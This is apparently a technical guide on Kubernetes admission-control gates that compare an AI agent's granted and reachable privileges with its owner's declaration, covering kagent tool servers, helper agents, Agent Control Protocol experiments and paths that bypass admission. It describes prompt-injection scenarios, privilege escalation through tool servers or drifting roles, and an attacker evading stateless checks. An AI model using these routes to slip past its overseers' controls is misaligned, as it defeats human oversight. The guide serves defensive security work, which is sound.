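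The SandboxAgent platform called `substrate` runs agents on an existing pool of workers, so starting an agent there may not create a pod for the gate to check. The Helm chart turns this platform off by default, and a policy can refuse it by name.

Network defaults can also exceed a declaration. Unless a SandboxTemplate sets its own rules, its sandboxes can contact any public internet address but no private ones. The triage agent's owner declared only one external address, `tickets.example.com`, so the default allows more than the owner declared. It probably also blocks the API server, which usually has a private address inside the cluster.

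#### Checks that the projects provide

Both projects use validation rules in their resource types. For example, kagent doesn't let an Agent both name an existing service account and configure a new one. These rules catch contradictions but have no access to a declaration.

Agent Sandbox also publishes an example ValidatingAdmissionPolicy for Sandboxes. It requires gVisor, forbids host access and added capabilities, and requires processor and memory limits. It also forbids service account tokens, including those in manually defined volumes. The project tests the policy with one acceptable Sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and all 18 tests pass.

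The example suits sandboxes that run code written by a model and don't need the Kubernetes API. It would reject the triage agent because of the agent's token. It doesn't restrict `serviceAccountName` or cover pods created without a Sandbox, so it supplements the pod policies but can't replace them.

#### Permissions of the Agent Sandbox controller

The controller has to create pods in every namespace that uses Sandboxes. skills.sh's *agent sandbox*, an unofficial guide to the older version 0.3.10, describes its RBAC permissions as cluster-wide. An operator can check a current installation by listing all cluster-wide bindings with their roles and service accounts:

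```
kubectl get clusterrolebindings -o wide
```

### Comparing an agent's tools with its declaration

A kagent Agent usually gets its tools from MCP servers. The `AgentDeclaration` for the triage agent could list the ones its owner accepts:

```yaml
tools:
  namespace: support
  server: triage-tools
  names: ["k8s_get_resources", "k8s_get_pod_logs", "k8s_get_events"]
```

kagent's *tools ecosystem* shows an agent with these three tools and one other. A native policy with the same kind of parameter as before can compare the two lists:

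```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["kagent.dev"]
      apiVersions: ["v1alpha2"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["agents", "sandboxagents"]
  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.type == 'Declarative'"
    message: the agent must list its tools
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?declarative.?tools.orValue([]).all(t,
      t.type == 'McpServer'
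      && t.mcpServer.kind == 'RemoteMCPServer'
      && t.mcpServer.name == params.tools.server
      && t.mcpServer.?namespace.orValue(object.metadata.namespace)
      == params.tools.namespace
      && size(t.mcpServer.?toolNames.orValue([])) > 0
      && t.mcpServer.toolNames.all(n, n in params.tools.names))
    message: the agent has a tool that its owner did not declare
```

The first validation rejects kagent's other kind of agent, "bring your own", in which a container image supplies the whole program and the resource has no tool list. The second checks the server and the tool names in every tool entry, because two servers can offer different tools under the same name. It also rejects an empty list of names, which software could treat as permission to use every tool.

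If Dana adds `shell`, a tool on kagent's server that runs commands, the policy refuses the Agent. It also refuses an entry of type `Agent`, which makes another agent available as a tool. Such an entry would let the triage agent use the other agent's tools indirectly, so the gate would have to include those tools in the comparison.

Even a matching tool list may be incomplete. kagent documents built-in tools for shell commands and file editing in its Python runtime, but the `tools` field accepts only MCP servers and other agents, so it can't list them. An operator should test which built-in tools a deployed agent has. These tools run with the pod's token and Secrets, so the limits on the pod still apply to them.

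#### Human approval

An Agent can also list tools under `requireApproval`. According to kagent, the agent pauses before it uses one of them until a person approves or rejects the call. Other tools run without waiting. The declaration could name the tools that need approval, and another validation could require the Agent to list them under `requireApproval`.

Both lists are settings of the agent rather than permissions on the tool server. If the server accepts requests from any program that can connect to it, a compromised process in the agent's pod could call the server directly and use tools that neither list allows. The server therefore needs to authenticate callers and check each call itself.

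### Why a tool's name doesn't show its permissions

The tool `k8s_get_resources` retrieves Kubernetes objects, but its name doesn't indicate which types it can retrieve or from which namespaces. That depends on the permissions of the tool server's service account, which appear to be almost unlimited in kagent's default installation.

The chart installs the tool server and at least nine ready-made agents, and its controller watches every namespace. The tool server's default role is `cluster-admin`, as Mori (2026) confirms in *feat(helm): configurable RBAC with read-only ClusterRole support*, a change that kagent merged in February. Mori kept this default for compatibility and added options to narrow the role. The kagent chart doesn't list a different default, so a standard installation presumably still gives the server full control of the cluster.

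The triage agent's own service account can then have no roles. Its granted RBAC permissions, G, are fewer than the seven its owner declared, and the comparison G ⊆ D passes. Yet the agent can read Secrets in any namespace if `k8s_get_resources` forwards its request, because the API server checks the tool server's permissions rather than the agent's. This makes the tool server a confused deputy. A calculation of reachable privilege therefore has to include what the listed tools can do with the tool server's account.

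An operator has three ways to narrow that account:

| Tool server's role | Consequence for the triage agent |
|---|---|
| Default, `cluster-admin` | Its tools can use any permission in the cluster |
| `rbac.readOnly=true` | Its tools can read core objects in every namespace, but not Secrets |
| `rbac.create=false`, with the operator's own Role in `support` | Its tools can use only the seven declared permissions |

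Only the last row meets R ⊆ D. It requires a separate tool server for this agent, or for agents with the same declaration, because agents that share a server share its permissions. kagent's `--read-only` option turns off tools that write but leaves the account's permissions unchanged.

Access to the agents is another weak point of the default installation. The controller's authentication mode is `unsecure`, and the chart leaves its login proxy off. Anyone who can connect to the controller inside the cluster may therefore be able to give an agent instructions, and comparing tools would not prevent this.

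#### Tool servers outside the cluster

A policy engine can look up the roles of a tool server that runs in the cluster. If the server runs elsewhere, the Agent contains the server's name, the tool names and perhaps a reference to a Secret whose value kagent sends with each call. The RemoteMCPServer object adds the server's web address. This information doesn't show what the server may do in the ticketing system or database it connects to, and the server's operator can expand those permissions without sending a request to Kubernetes.

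The server could publish a list of its permissions, but the gate would then depend on that list being accurate, even if the server signed it. As with any external credential, the owner of the other system has to restrict access, and the declaration can record that someone has confirmed this.

The gate can still protect the connection that the approver reviewed. If Dana is allowed to edit RemoteMCPServer objects, she can keep the approved name and change the address it points to, so those objects need the same protection as declarations.

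### Agents that deploy other agents

Agents can also be requesters. Suppose `planner`, an agent in the namespace `agents`, starts a helper agent for each task. When `planner` submits the helper's specification, the API server records `planner` as the requester, just as it records Dana. The helper runs under a different account, and the gate should compare the helper's privileges with the helper's own declaration.

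`planner` must not be able to write that declaration. Otherwise, an attacker who plants instructions in text that `planner` reads could make it approve a more powerful helper and then start it. People can instead approve a few kinds of helper in advance and let `planner` choose among them. Warm pools suit this arrangement because `planner` then needs permission to create claims but not pods, Sandboxes or roles.

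An example from Agent Sandbox goes further by having a fixed program, rather than the model, request sandboxes. The program waits for new agent sessions and creates a sandbox for each one from a single pool. Text in a session can't change which pool the program uses. But because the program makes every request, an admission policy can't distinguish the people behind the sessions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommended that an agent pass on only a strict subset of its own access. For helpers, this rule prevents escalation but also excludes a useful design. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a "reader" agent that handles untrusted logs with read-only tools, and a planner that never sees the raw text. The strict subset rule would stop the planner from starting the reader, because the reader has access that the planner deliberately lacks. A separate declaration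 for each agent, approved by people, permits this design.

### Policies matched to agent identities

Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, assumes that an attacker can take complete control of an agent through prompt injection, so every safeguard has to work even when that happens. Its seven technical layers cover identity, authorization and admission, isolation of running code, networks, tools, data, and detection. Human approval and spending limits apply across all seven.

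An agent in this design sends each tool call to a gateway instead of calling the Kubernetes API. The gateway checks the tool and its arguments and forwards permitted calls to a tool server. The API server's admission policies repeat some of these checks, and they still apply if someone steals an agent's token and calls the API server directly, bypassing the gateway.

The paper's example policy uses a match condition to select requests from service accounts in the `agents` namespace. It covers create, update and delete operations on Deployments, StatefulSets and their `scale` subresources, which set the number of copies. The table shows how the policy affects requests from those accounts, assuming that RBAC allows each one.

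| Agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Change a Deployment in `agents` or in a namespace that starts with `kube-` | Refused |
| Delete a Deployment or StatefulSet | Refused |
| Update a Deployment to zero copies | Refused |
| Create a Deployment in `support` | Admitted |
| Change a Deployment in `support` to run as `deployer` | Admitted |
| Create a pod, Job, DaemonSet, Sandbox or kagent Agent | Not checked |
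| Create a RoleBinding | Not checked |

The example therefore restricts a few damaging actions and leaves other layers to control the agent's privileges. The paper recommends roles that are read-only by default and have no access to Secrets or RBAC objects. Those roles would block many of the requests in the lower rows.

The rule against scaling to zero needs a test before anyone relies on it. It admits any object without a `replicas` field, and Kubernetes may omit that field from a `scale` request when the value is zero, so the rule could admit the requests it is meant to block. Treating a missing value as zero for `scale` requests would fix this.

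A larger gap is that the example policy doesn't match the tool servers' accounts. In the paper's reference design, tool servers run in their own namespace and make changes under those accounts, so the policy wouldn't apply to ordinary tool calls, although one of the paper's attack scenarios relies on it to stop such a call. The paper also suggests that agents impersonate the user who made the request. The API server would then record the user's name, which the policy wouldn't match either. The paper's description of the whole design does call for policies that match both agents and tool servers, so an operator should add the tool servers' accounts to the policy's condition.

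Podala Narasimha evaluates the framework only with a table of threats and defences and four imagined attacks, and leaves measurements of attack success, delay and cost to future work. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on these measurements, because the API server demonstrably applies admission policies to requests that bypass a gateway. The claim that several layers would stop a real attack still needs evidence.

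#### An allow-list for agents as requesters

The paper's example works as a deny-list, so it misses any type of workload that it doesn't name. The following allow-list lets agents in `agents` write only claims, and only for the pool `approved-helpers`:

```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["*/*"]
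  matchConditions:
  - name: requester-is-an-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith(
      'system:serviceaccount:agents:')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.resource.group == 'extensions.agents.x-k8s.io'
      && request.resource.resource == 'sandboxclaims'
      && (request.operation == 'DELETE'
      || object.spec.warmPoolRef.name == 'approved-helpers')
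    message: agents may write only claims for approved helpers
```

The policy applies to what `planner` submits but not to the pods the controller then creates, so the pod policies have to cover those. Helpers that call the API need accounts that the condition also matches, because a helper running under an account in another namespace could submit requests that `planner` isn't allowed to.

The policy also doesn't track earlier requests. If `planner` submits 500 claims, the API server checks each one separately, and they all pass. A Kubernetes ResourceQuota can cap the number of objects in a namespace, but not the rate at which an agent creates and deletes them.

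### Admission control for individual actions

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) applies admission control to an agent's actions. The protocol (ACP) is a draft standard with a reference implementation. Before each action, it confirms the agent's identity and checks a signed token for the relevant capability. It then calculates a risk score from the request and the agent's recent history, and admits the action, refuses it or passes it to a person. It issues a single-use token for an admitted action and records the decision in a signed log.

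ACP's main addition is that its decisions take an agent's past actions into account. In one experiment, an agent submitted 500 financial transfers, each valid on its own and each with a risk score of 35. A policy engine that used the same scoring but kept no history approved all 500. ACP let the agent carry out 2 without human involvement, began escalating after 3 actions and refused further ones after 11.

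The result follows almost directly from the design, because an engine without memory has to treat equivalent requests alike. It shows that history matters for such limits, but it doesn't measure how well ACP separates attacks from legitimate work. The same settings would also interrupt a legitimate batch of 500 transfers.

Fernandez also reports that under version 2.0 of the scoring rules, ACP refused valid requests in one context because frequent harmless actions in another had raised the agent's risk score. Version 3.0 counts repetition separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource, and still refuses repeated actions at the same threshold.

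Another experiment tested an attacker who knew the scoring formula. The attacker kept every request within the rules, so none triggered the enforcement boundary. A separate monitor detected the falling rate of interventions three batches before it reached zero. This can alert an operator, but the individual checks don't stop the attack.

The implementation is fast when it can access its records quickly. A typical decision took between 739 and 832 nanoseconds, and ten parallel workers handled 920,000 requests per second. When Fernandez added a 5-millisecond delay to the store of past actions, throughput fell to 470 requests per second. Several gateways would need a shared database, and its delay could therefore determine how fast the system runs in practice.

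Fernandez also checked a two-agent formal model of the protocol across 4,294,930,695 distinct states and found no violation of 11 safety rules. The implementation passed 73 signed test cases. These results support the claim that ACP follows its own rules, but they don't show whether the rules suit a particular agent.

The experiment with several agents matters most for `planner`. ACP counts each agent's actions separately, so *N* agents working on the same resource could carry out 2*N* actions before it intervened. Fernandez presents this as a success because the total grows no faster than the number of agents. But if `planner` can create 100 helpers with separate identities, they can carry out 200 actions before ACP intervenes. The effectiveness of the limit on actions therefore depends partly on a limit on how many agents `planner` may create.

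#### What each check can establish

A check at deployment uses the specification and the cluster's stored objects, while a check at each action uses the request and, in ACP, the history of earlier requests.

| Question | Check at deployment | Check at each action |
|---|---|---|
| Which service account, roles and Secrets does the agent have? | Yes, for those recorded in the cluster | Only as far as they appear in the action |
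| Does it have excess permissions that it hasn't used? | Yes | No |
| Which arguments does it send to a tool? | No | Yes |
| Does it read data it may read but doesn't need? | No | Sometimes, from the arguments and history |
| Has it repeated an action too often? | No | Yes, if the check keeps a history |
| What may a remote tool server do? | No | No, only what the agent requests from it |

Suppose a log line contains hidden instructions for the triage agent. If the instructions are to list Secrets, a correct deployment check has already ensured that the agent lacks the permission. If they are to copy a customer's log into a public ticket, each step may use a permission that the owner declared. Only a check on the action itself could detect the unusual destination or content, and only if someone had written a rule for it.

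Checks on an agent's actions can also cover reads, which Kubernetes admission control never examines, but they work only if the actions go through them. Podala Narasimha's design ensures this with network rules that give the agent no route to the API server. A deployment gate can support this by refusing an agent's pod if it has an undeclared API token, uses the host's network or lacks the label that selects the restrictive network policy.

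## Requests the gate does not see and changes after admission

Even a correct policy checks only the requests that reach admission control and match its rules, and it checks each one only once. That leaves four ways for an agent to gain privileges its owner didn't declare.

| Gap | Cause | Access it requires | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path outside admission | Admission control covers only writes and connections made through the API server | A read permission, a permission on nodes, or access to a machine | Withhold that permission or access |
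| Incomplete coverage | No rule matches the request | Permission to submit an object that the rules leave out, or to change a label they depend on | Match more requests |
| Missing gate | Nobody has created the policy yet, or someone has deleted it | Permission to deploy during the interval, or to delete policies | Load policies from disk |
| Drift | Roles and bindings change after the agent starts | Permission to write roles or bindings | Repeat the comparison regularly |

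### Paths outside admission control

Reads are the most common case, because Kubernetes doesn't run admission control on them. The operator has to withhold the read permission itself.

Requests can also bypass the gate through the kubelet, the program that runs the pods on each machine. Its API provides metrics and container logs and can run commands inside containers. A policy that stops people from opening a shell in an agent's pod through the API server does not stop someone with access to the kubelet's API from opening one that way.

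The `nodes/proxy` permission gives access to all of this. Operators have often granted it to monitoring tools that only needed to read a few figures. Kubernetes explains in its list of ways to bypass the API server that `get` alone is enough to run commands, because some kubelet endpoints accept interactive connections that begin as an HTTP GET request, which the kubelet authorizes as `get`. Security researchers demonstrated the problem in early 2026. According to Kubernetes (2026), dozens of widely used Helm charts carry this risk in their default roles.

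Suppose the triage agent's owner also wants it to report when a machine is short of memory. If the operator grants `get` on `nodes/proxy`, the agent can reach every container on the machines concerned, along with any service account tokens in them. A narrower rule is enough:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/metrics", "nodes/stats"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Version 1.36 made similar narrow permissions permanent for the kubelet's list of pods, its health checks and its configuration. For these, the kubelet checks the narrow permission first and then accepts `nodes/proxy` as a fallback, so that existing tools keep working. Upgrading therefore takes nothing away from an account that already has the broad permission. An operator can check for it with this command:

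```
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy \
  --as system:serviceaccount:support:triage-agent
```

Other software needs the same check. A monitoring tool with `nodes/proxy` could run commands in the triage agent's pod and use its token, even if the agent's own permissions match its declaration. Kubernetes suggests that policy engines flag or refuse bindings that grant `nodes/proxy` where a narrower permission exists, and this rule is worth applying to the whole cluster.

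The kubelet may also accept callers who have no permissions, because its default configuration allows anonymous requests. Most Kubernetes providers change this default. Operators should require authentication, turn off the kubelet's unauthenticated read-only port, and let only known addresses connect to its main port.

#### Pods defined in files

The kubelet can start pods without the API server. It runs any pod described in a configured directory on its machine or at a configured web address. Kubernetes calls these static pods. The kubelet normally registers them with the API server so that people can list them. If an admission policy refuses the registration, the pod still runs but is missing from the list, which makes it harder to notice.

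Static pods can't mount Secrets from the cluster, but they can mount the machine's directories, which may contain other pods' credentials. To create one, an attacker needs write access to the directory or web address specified in the kubelet settings, or to the settings themselves. An agent could get that access through a pod that mounts host directories, but the pod policies described earlier refuse such pods. Kubernetes recommends turning static pods off on machines that don't need them, restricting access to the files, and recording all access centrally, because some static pods may be visible only to tools on the machine.

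#### The database and the container runtime

The cluster's database, etcd, usually lets anyone with a certificate it trusts read and change every object, even if an operator issued the certificate only for health checks. Kubernetes recommends a dedicated certificate authority for etcd and network rules that admit only trusted addresses.

The container runtime has a socket, a special file through which the kubelet starts containers. Anyone who can open it can start containers too. A pod can reach it by mounting the socket or a directory above it, so a ban on host directories covers this path. Admission control can help with all the paths in this group only beforehand, by refusing the role or pod field that would give an agent access.

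### Requests that no rule matches

Exploiting incomplete coverage takes no special access. If the operator had applied the service account rule only to Deployments, Dana could run the agent as `deployer` in a Job or a bare pod, using permissions that the built-in `edit` role already gives her. The earlier policy matches pods because Deployments, Jobs and the controllers for agent resources normally all lead to a request to create a pod.

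Other gaps are harder to notice when reading a policy:

| Rule | Request it leaves out | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only `CREATE` | A change to an existing role | Add `UPDATE` |
| Matches the resource `*` | A request to a subresource, such as `serviceaccounts/token` | Use `*/*`, or name the subresource |
| Matches one API version, with `matchPolicy: Exact` | The same object submitted through another version | Use `Equivalent` |
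| Selects objects by label | An object without the label | Select by type and namespace |
| Exempts namespaces with a custom label | Anything in a namespace that someone has relabelled | Exempt namespaces by name |

The asterisk is especially confusing because it has two meanings. In an RBAC role, `*` covers resources and their subresources, but in an admission rule it covers only resources, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Someone with a wildcard role can therefore send subresource requests that a wildcard admission policy doesn't cover.

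#### Ephemeral containers and the flaws of 2023

An ephemeral container is a temporary container that someone adds to a running pod, usually to investigate a fault. Two of Kubernetes' own admission plugins once failed to check them.

Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2727* concerns ImagePolicyWebhook, a plugin that sends the names of a pod's images to an outside service for approval. The plugin didn't apply its restrictions to ephemeral containers, so users could run images that the service would have refused.

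The second flaw involved the now-deprecated annotation `kubernetes.io/enforce-mountable-secrets`. Zhang (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2728*, explained on behalf of the Kubernetes security committee that an ephemeral container could refer to a Secret that the annotation should have ruled out.

Kubernetes rated both flaws as medium severity, on the assumption that the attacker already had high privileges. Each flaw affected only clusters that used both the relevant check and ephemeral containers. Both were present in versions 1.24.14 and earlier, 1.25.0 to 1.25.10, 1.26.0 to 1.26.5, and 1.27.0 to 1.27.2. Kubernetes published fixed releases for the flaw in the Secrets check on 14 June 2023. For clusters that couldn't upgrade at once, OpenCVE's *CVE 2023 2727* lists a workaround for the image flaw, which was to apply the same restriction to ephemeral containers through Gatekeeper or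 Kyverno.

The upgrades fixed the two plugins, but an operator's own policy can repeat the mistake. The earlier rules on host access have this gap, because they run only when someone creates a pod and check only ordinary and init containers. Ephemeral containers arrive later, through the subresource `pods/ephemeralcontainers`. Enforcing the Restricted level of the Pod Security Standards in `support` covers their security settings but not their images. An unapproved image could then run inside the agent's pod and use the pod's token. The simplest fix is to refuse ephemeral containers in the agent's namespace:

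```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  validations:
  - expression: "false"
    message: agent pods may not receive ephemeral containers
```

The expression is always false, so the policy refuses every matching request. Its policy binding needs the same namespace selector as the pod policy.

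#### Exempt namespaces and exempt requests

Many policies exempt `kube-system` because a faulty rule there could stop the cluster's own components. The exemption applies to everyone who can create pods in that namespace, so neither agents nor ordinary developers should have write access to it.

One example policy in the Kubernetes documentation skips any namespace whose `runlevel` label is `0` or `1`. Anyone who can change a namespace's labels, or create a namespace and choose its labels, could exempt that namespace from the policy. For a baseline rule, such as a ban on privileged containers, it is safer to cover every namespace and list the exceptions by name, so that new namespaces are covered from the start.

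Kubernetes also deliberately exempts some requests, including token reviews, which check who a caller is, and access reviews, which check what an account may do. A rule that blocked them could break the cluster's own authentication. Native policies have always skipped these requests, and according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, webhooks also skip them by default from version 1.37. A webhook that limits who can look up other accounts' permissions therefore stops receiving those requests after the upgrade. When the API server starts, it logs the configurations that explicitly name the exempt requests, and operators can restore the old behaviour for about a year. The exemption doesn't include requests to issue service account tokens, so policies can still cover those.

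### Policies that are missing or deleted

Most admission policies are objects in the cluster, so the API server on a new cluster accepts requests before anyone has created the policies. A new webhook configuration then takes a few more seconds to take effect. According to Kubernetes, this interval can be significant when an operator restores a cluster from a backup or after a database failure. If a pipeline deploys the triage agent during that time, nothing compares its privileges with the declaration. Creating the policy afterwards doesn't remove an excessive binding that the cluster has already stored.

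Someone with permission to delete policies can remove the gate later. Ordinary policies and webhooks can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply them to admission policies or webhook configurations. Someone who controls the API server's startup options can turn off admission plugins.

#### Loading policies from disk

Manifest-based admission control addresses the first two problems by letting the API server load policies from files on its own disk. It was an alpha feature, off by default, in version 1.36, released in April 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). It moved to beta in August with version 1.37, the current release, and is now on by default (Kubernetes, 2026), but it does nothing until an operator supplies files. The next release, 1.38, is planned for 16 December.

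To load native policies this way, the operator puts a directory path in the `staticManifestsDir` field of the `ValidatingAdmissionPolicy` plugin's settings, which are in the API server's admission configuration file.

The files in that directory contain ordinary policies and policy bindings, except that every name must end in `.static.k8s.io`. The API server isn't ready to serve requests until it has loaded them all, which closes the gap at startup. The policies also keep working when the database is unavailable.

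Because nobody can change these policies through the API, Kubernetes allows them to apply to other admission policies. The one below protects the triage agent's native policies and their policy bindings, provided that all their names start with `triage-agent`:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-triage-gate.static.k8s.io
spec:
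  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
  validations:
  - expression: "!oldObject.metadata.name.startsWith('triage-agent')"
    message: this policy protects the triage agent's admission rules
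---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-triage-gate.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: protect-triage-gate.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

If an administrator tries to delete `triage-agent-roles.example.com`, the API server refuses. The platform team has to edit the file on disk before it can make a legitimate change to that policy. Kubernetes' example instead protects objects that carry a certain label. That is more flexible, but someone has to remember to add the label.

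An operator can protect Kyverno's or Gatekeeper's webhook configurations in the same way, but Kyverno maintains its own webhooks, so the rule must let Kyverno's service account update them.

#### What policies on disk can't do

Policies on disk can't refer to anything in the cluster. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists the restrictions:

- A policy can't have a parameter object, so it can't read an `AgentDeclaration`. The operator has to write the declared values into the expression.
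- A policy binding can refer only to a policy from the same set of files.
- A webhook needs a fixed web address, because the cluster's internal network may not be available when the API server starts.

A practical division is to keep on disk the rules that govern host access and those that protect other policies, and to leave the comparison with each agent's declaration in the cluster. A disk policy can still restrict who may write `AgentDeclaration` objects, which protects them even from accounts with wildcard roles.

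The API server won't start if one of the files is invalid, but if someone introduces an error while the server is running, it logs the error and keeps the previous version. An operator who has just tightened a rule may therefore believe the new version is active when it isn't, so failed reloads should trigger an alert.

Clusters often run several API servers, and each loads its own files. If one of three servers lacks the new policy, Dana's request may pass or fail depending on which server receives it. Each server's metrics include a hash of its loaded files, so monitoring software can detect a mismatch. The policies don't appear in `kubectl`, so people have to identify them in audit records and metrics by the reserved ending of their names.

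Kubernetes says the feature can guarantee that a cluster administrator can't remove baseline policies. This is true of requests through the API, but an administrator who can run a pod with access to the API server's machine could change the files there. Kubernetes' example policy banning privileged containers exempts `kube-system`, so it wouldn't stop an administrator who can create pods in that namespace. The example also has the gap described earlier, because its expression checks ephemeral containers but its rule matches only `pods`, not the subresource that adds them.

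### Changes to roles and bindings after admission

A running agent can use a new permission immediately, so the only chance to refuse it is when someone changes the role or binding, and some of those changes don't mention the agent.

#### Roles that Kubernetes assembles

An aggregated ClusterRole specifies labels, and a controller fills it with the rules of every other ClusterRole that carries those labels. As Jia explains on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's developer site, the built-in roles `view`, `edit` and `admin` work this way. Installing an extension can add permissions to these roles, and every agent that holds one of them receives the permissions added to it.

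Upgrades can change built-in roles too. For example, Kubernetes automatically added the new kubelet permissions to the role `system:kubelet-api-admin`.

The controller makes its changes through the API server, so a policy on ClusterRoles can block them if it doesn't exempt system controllers. It is simpler not to give agents aggregated or built-in roles, because a plain Role changes only when someone edits it.

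#### How five acceptable requests add up

Suppose the platform team turns `agent-log-reader`, the shared ClusterRole from the earlier example, into an aggregated role with the triage agent's seven declared permissions. It also changes the policies to let a RoleBinding in `support` give the agent this role. The policy that compares a role's rules with the declaration still covers only Roles, not ClusterRoles.

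The table shows five requests in order, with the size of the agent's granted privilege (G) and reachable privilege (R) after each. As before, `deployer` starts with 12 permissions that the agent lacks, and the count leaves out any Secrets that a new pod could mount.

| Request | Why it passes | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind `agent-log-reader` to the agent | All seven permissions are declared | 7 | 7 |
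| Create a ClusterRole with `create` on `pods` and the label that `agent-log-reader` collects | No agent holds this role | 7 | 7 |
| The controller copies the new rule into `agent-log-reader` | The policy doesn't cover ClusterRoles | 8 | 20 |
| In `support`, give `delete` on `events` to all of the cluster's service accounts | The policies leave out this group | 9 | 21 |
| In `support`, give `deployer` permission to `update` ConfigMaps | The binding doesn't include the agent | 9 | 22 |

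The agent now has two undeclared permissions and can reach 13 more, although only the first request names the agent. This could have happened without bad faith, since the person who created the second ClusterRole may have copied the label from an example.

A rule on ClusterRoles would have blocked the controller's change, and a rule on bindings to large groups could have required approval for the fourth request. But the last request may be proper for `deployer`. It affects the triage agent only because the agent can create pods in the same namespace, and a policy that checks a single binding can't detect that.

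A second binding for the same account can also complete a dangerous pair of permissions, such as requesting and approving client certificates. A check against a deny-list of such pairs has to cover all of the agent's roles together.

Letting software maintain the bindings can reduce drift. Mirantis' *Roles Management* describes RBAC Manager, an operator from Fairwinds that creates roles, bindings and service accounts from one object and keeps them in line with it. This gives approvers a single place to review. But RBAC Manager needs broad rights over roles and bindings, so anyone who can edit its objects may be able to use those rights. The operator also has to look separately for bindings created by hand.

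### Testing whether the gate refuses what it should

Server-side dry runs can also find coverage gaps, if the operator uses them to submit specifications that the gate must refuse. One bad specification per rule isn't enough for this, since most of the gaps above involve the same violation arriving by a different route. For the triage agent, the tests could include:

- A pod that runs as `deployer`, submitted directly and from a controller's account.
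- An ephemeral container added to the agent's running pod.
- An extra permission added to an existing role, as well as a new role that contains it.
- A binding that reaches the agent through a group.
- The deletion of one of the agent's policies.

The last test is a single command:

```
kubectl delete validatingadmissionpolicy \
  triage-agent-roles.example.com --dry-run=server
```

A test can give false reassurance if something other than the admission policy refuses the request. For example, if the test account isn't allowed to create pods, authorization rejects the request before any admission policy runs. Each test should therefore use an account that has the necessary permissions and check the error message as well as the refusal.

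Second, a dry run doesn't trigger the controllers that would act on a stored object. If Dana dry-runs a Deployment that names `deployer`, Kubernetes creates no pods from it, so the pod policy never runs and the Deployment appears acceptable. Testing the pod policy requires a dry run of the pod itself.

Kubernetes marks dry runs in the message it sends to webhooks, so an engine can avoid side effects such as updating a record elsewhere. The operator of a cluster with several API servers should send the tests to each one. The tests are most useful after an upgrade, a policy change or the installation of an extension, because each can alter which requests a rule matches.

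Dry runs can't test the paths outside admission control. For those, the operator has to check who holds `nodes/proxy`, who can read the API server's etcd certificates, and who can write to the static pod directories.

### Finding excess permissions in a running cluster

An operator has to examine the roles, bindings and pods stored in the cluster to find out what privileges an agent has already gained, because tests of new requests don't show them. The Kubernetes documentation describes periodic review of RBAC settings as vital.

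#### Background scans

The background scans in Gatekeeper and Kyverno can find old violations only if the policy works without a live request. A stored RoleBinding doesn't record who submitted it, so the scans can't check it against a rule that depends on the requester.

Policy engines let authors exclude such rules from background scans. SUSE's *Custom Resource Definitions (CRD)*, which documents another policy engine, describes a `backgroundAudit` setting that makes audits skip a policy when set to false. Kyverno's *Selecting Resources* includes a sample policy with background scanning turned off. Someone who copies the sample and changes only the rule will get no scan results for it, and could mistake the empty report for evidence that nothing breaks the rule. An operator can check that a rule is being scanned by keeping one harmless object that breaks it and confirming that every scan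 reports the object.

#### Recomputing reachable privilege

Scans apply one policy to one object at a time, so they can also miss a combination like the one in the table. A scheduled program can instead calculate all reachable privileges, which is often too slow to do during admission. It can then compare the result with the declaration and report each excess permission and the binding it came from.

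For the triage agent, this would report 15 excess permissions after the fifth request. Two come from its own roles and 13 from `deployer`.

If the calculation runs nightly, an agent could use an undeclared permission for almost a day before anyone notices. Running it after every change to a role or binding shortens that time to seconds or minutes, and a nightly run can still catch anything the change detection missed. The program needs only read access to roles, bindings, declarations and pods. It should run under an account, and in a namespace, that no agent can change.

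#### Permission graphs

A graph makes long chains of permissions easier to follow. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* introduces a tool that reads a cluster's objects and exports them to BloodHound, a program that security teams use to map attack paths in Microsoft's Active Directory. Pods, service accounts, roles and Secrets become points in the graph, connected by lines that represent bindings, mounted Secrets and impersonation rights. An analyst can look for every path from `triage-agent` to an account with `cluster-admin` rights.

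In one of IBM's examples, a pod's service account can read Secrets in its namespace. One Secret contains a credential for deploying workloads, which can run under an account with administrative access to the whole cluster. Someone reviewing the roles one at a time could easily miss this path because the credential that connects them is in a Secret.

A line in such a graph doesn't prove that an attack would work. In IBM's other example, an account that can create RoleBindings uses that permission to give itself a more powerful role, but Kubernetes' escalation check would normally refuse the binding. A reviewer should confirm each step before changing anything.

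The graph includes only what the collector has permission to read, and IBM says that an account with `cluster-admin` rights gives the fullest picture. Such an account is a risk, so it needs strict protection. So does the file where the tool saves the raw objects, which may contain passwords if the collector could read Secrets. The collector's requests appear in the audit log as large numbers of reads. If the collector always runs under its own account, the security team can tell a scheduled run from an intruder exploring the cluster.

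Bloodhound-Kube doesn't model network access in depth or cover many common custom resources, and queries can be demanding on large clusters. Operators can add rules for their own object types. On a cluster with agent platforms, the most useful rules would cover Sandboxes, kagent Agents and the tool servers they use, because an agent's tools may have far more permissions than its own account.

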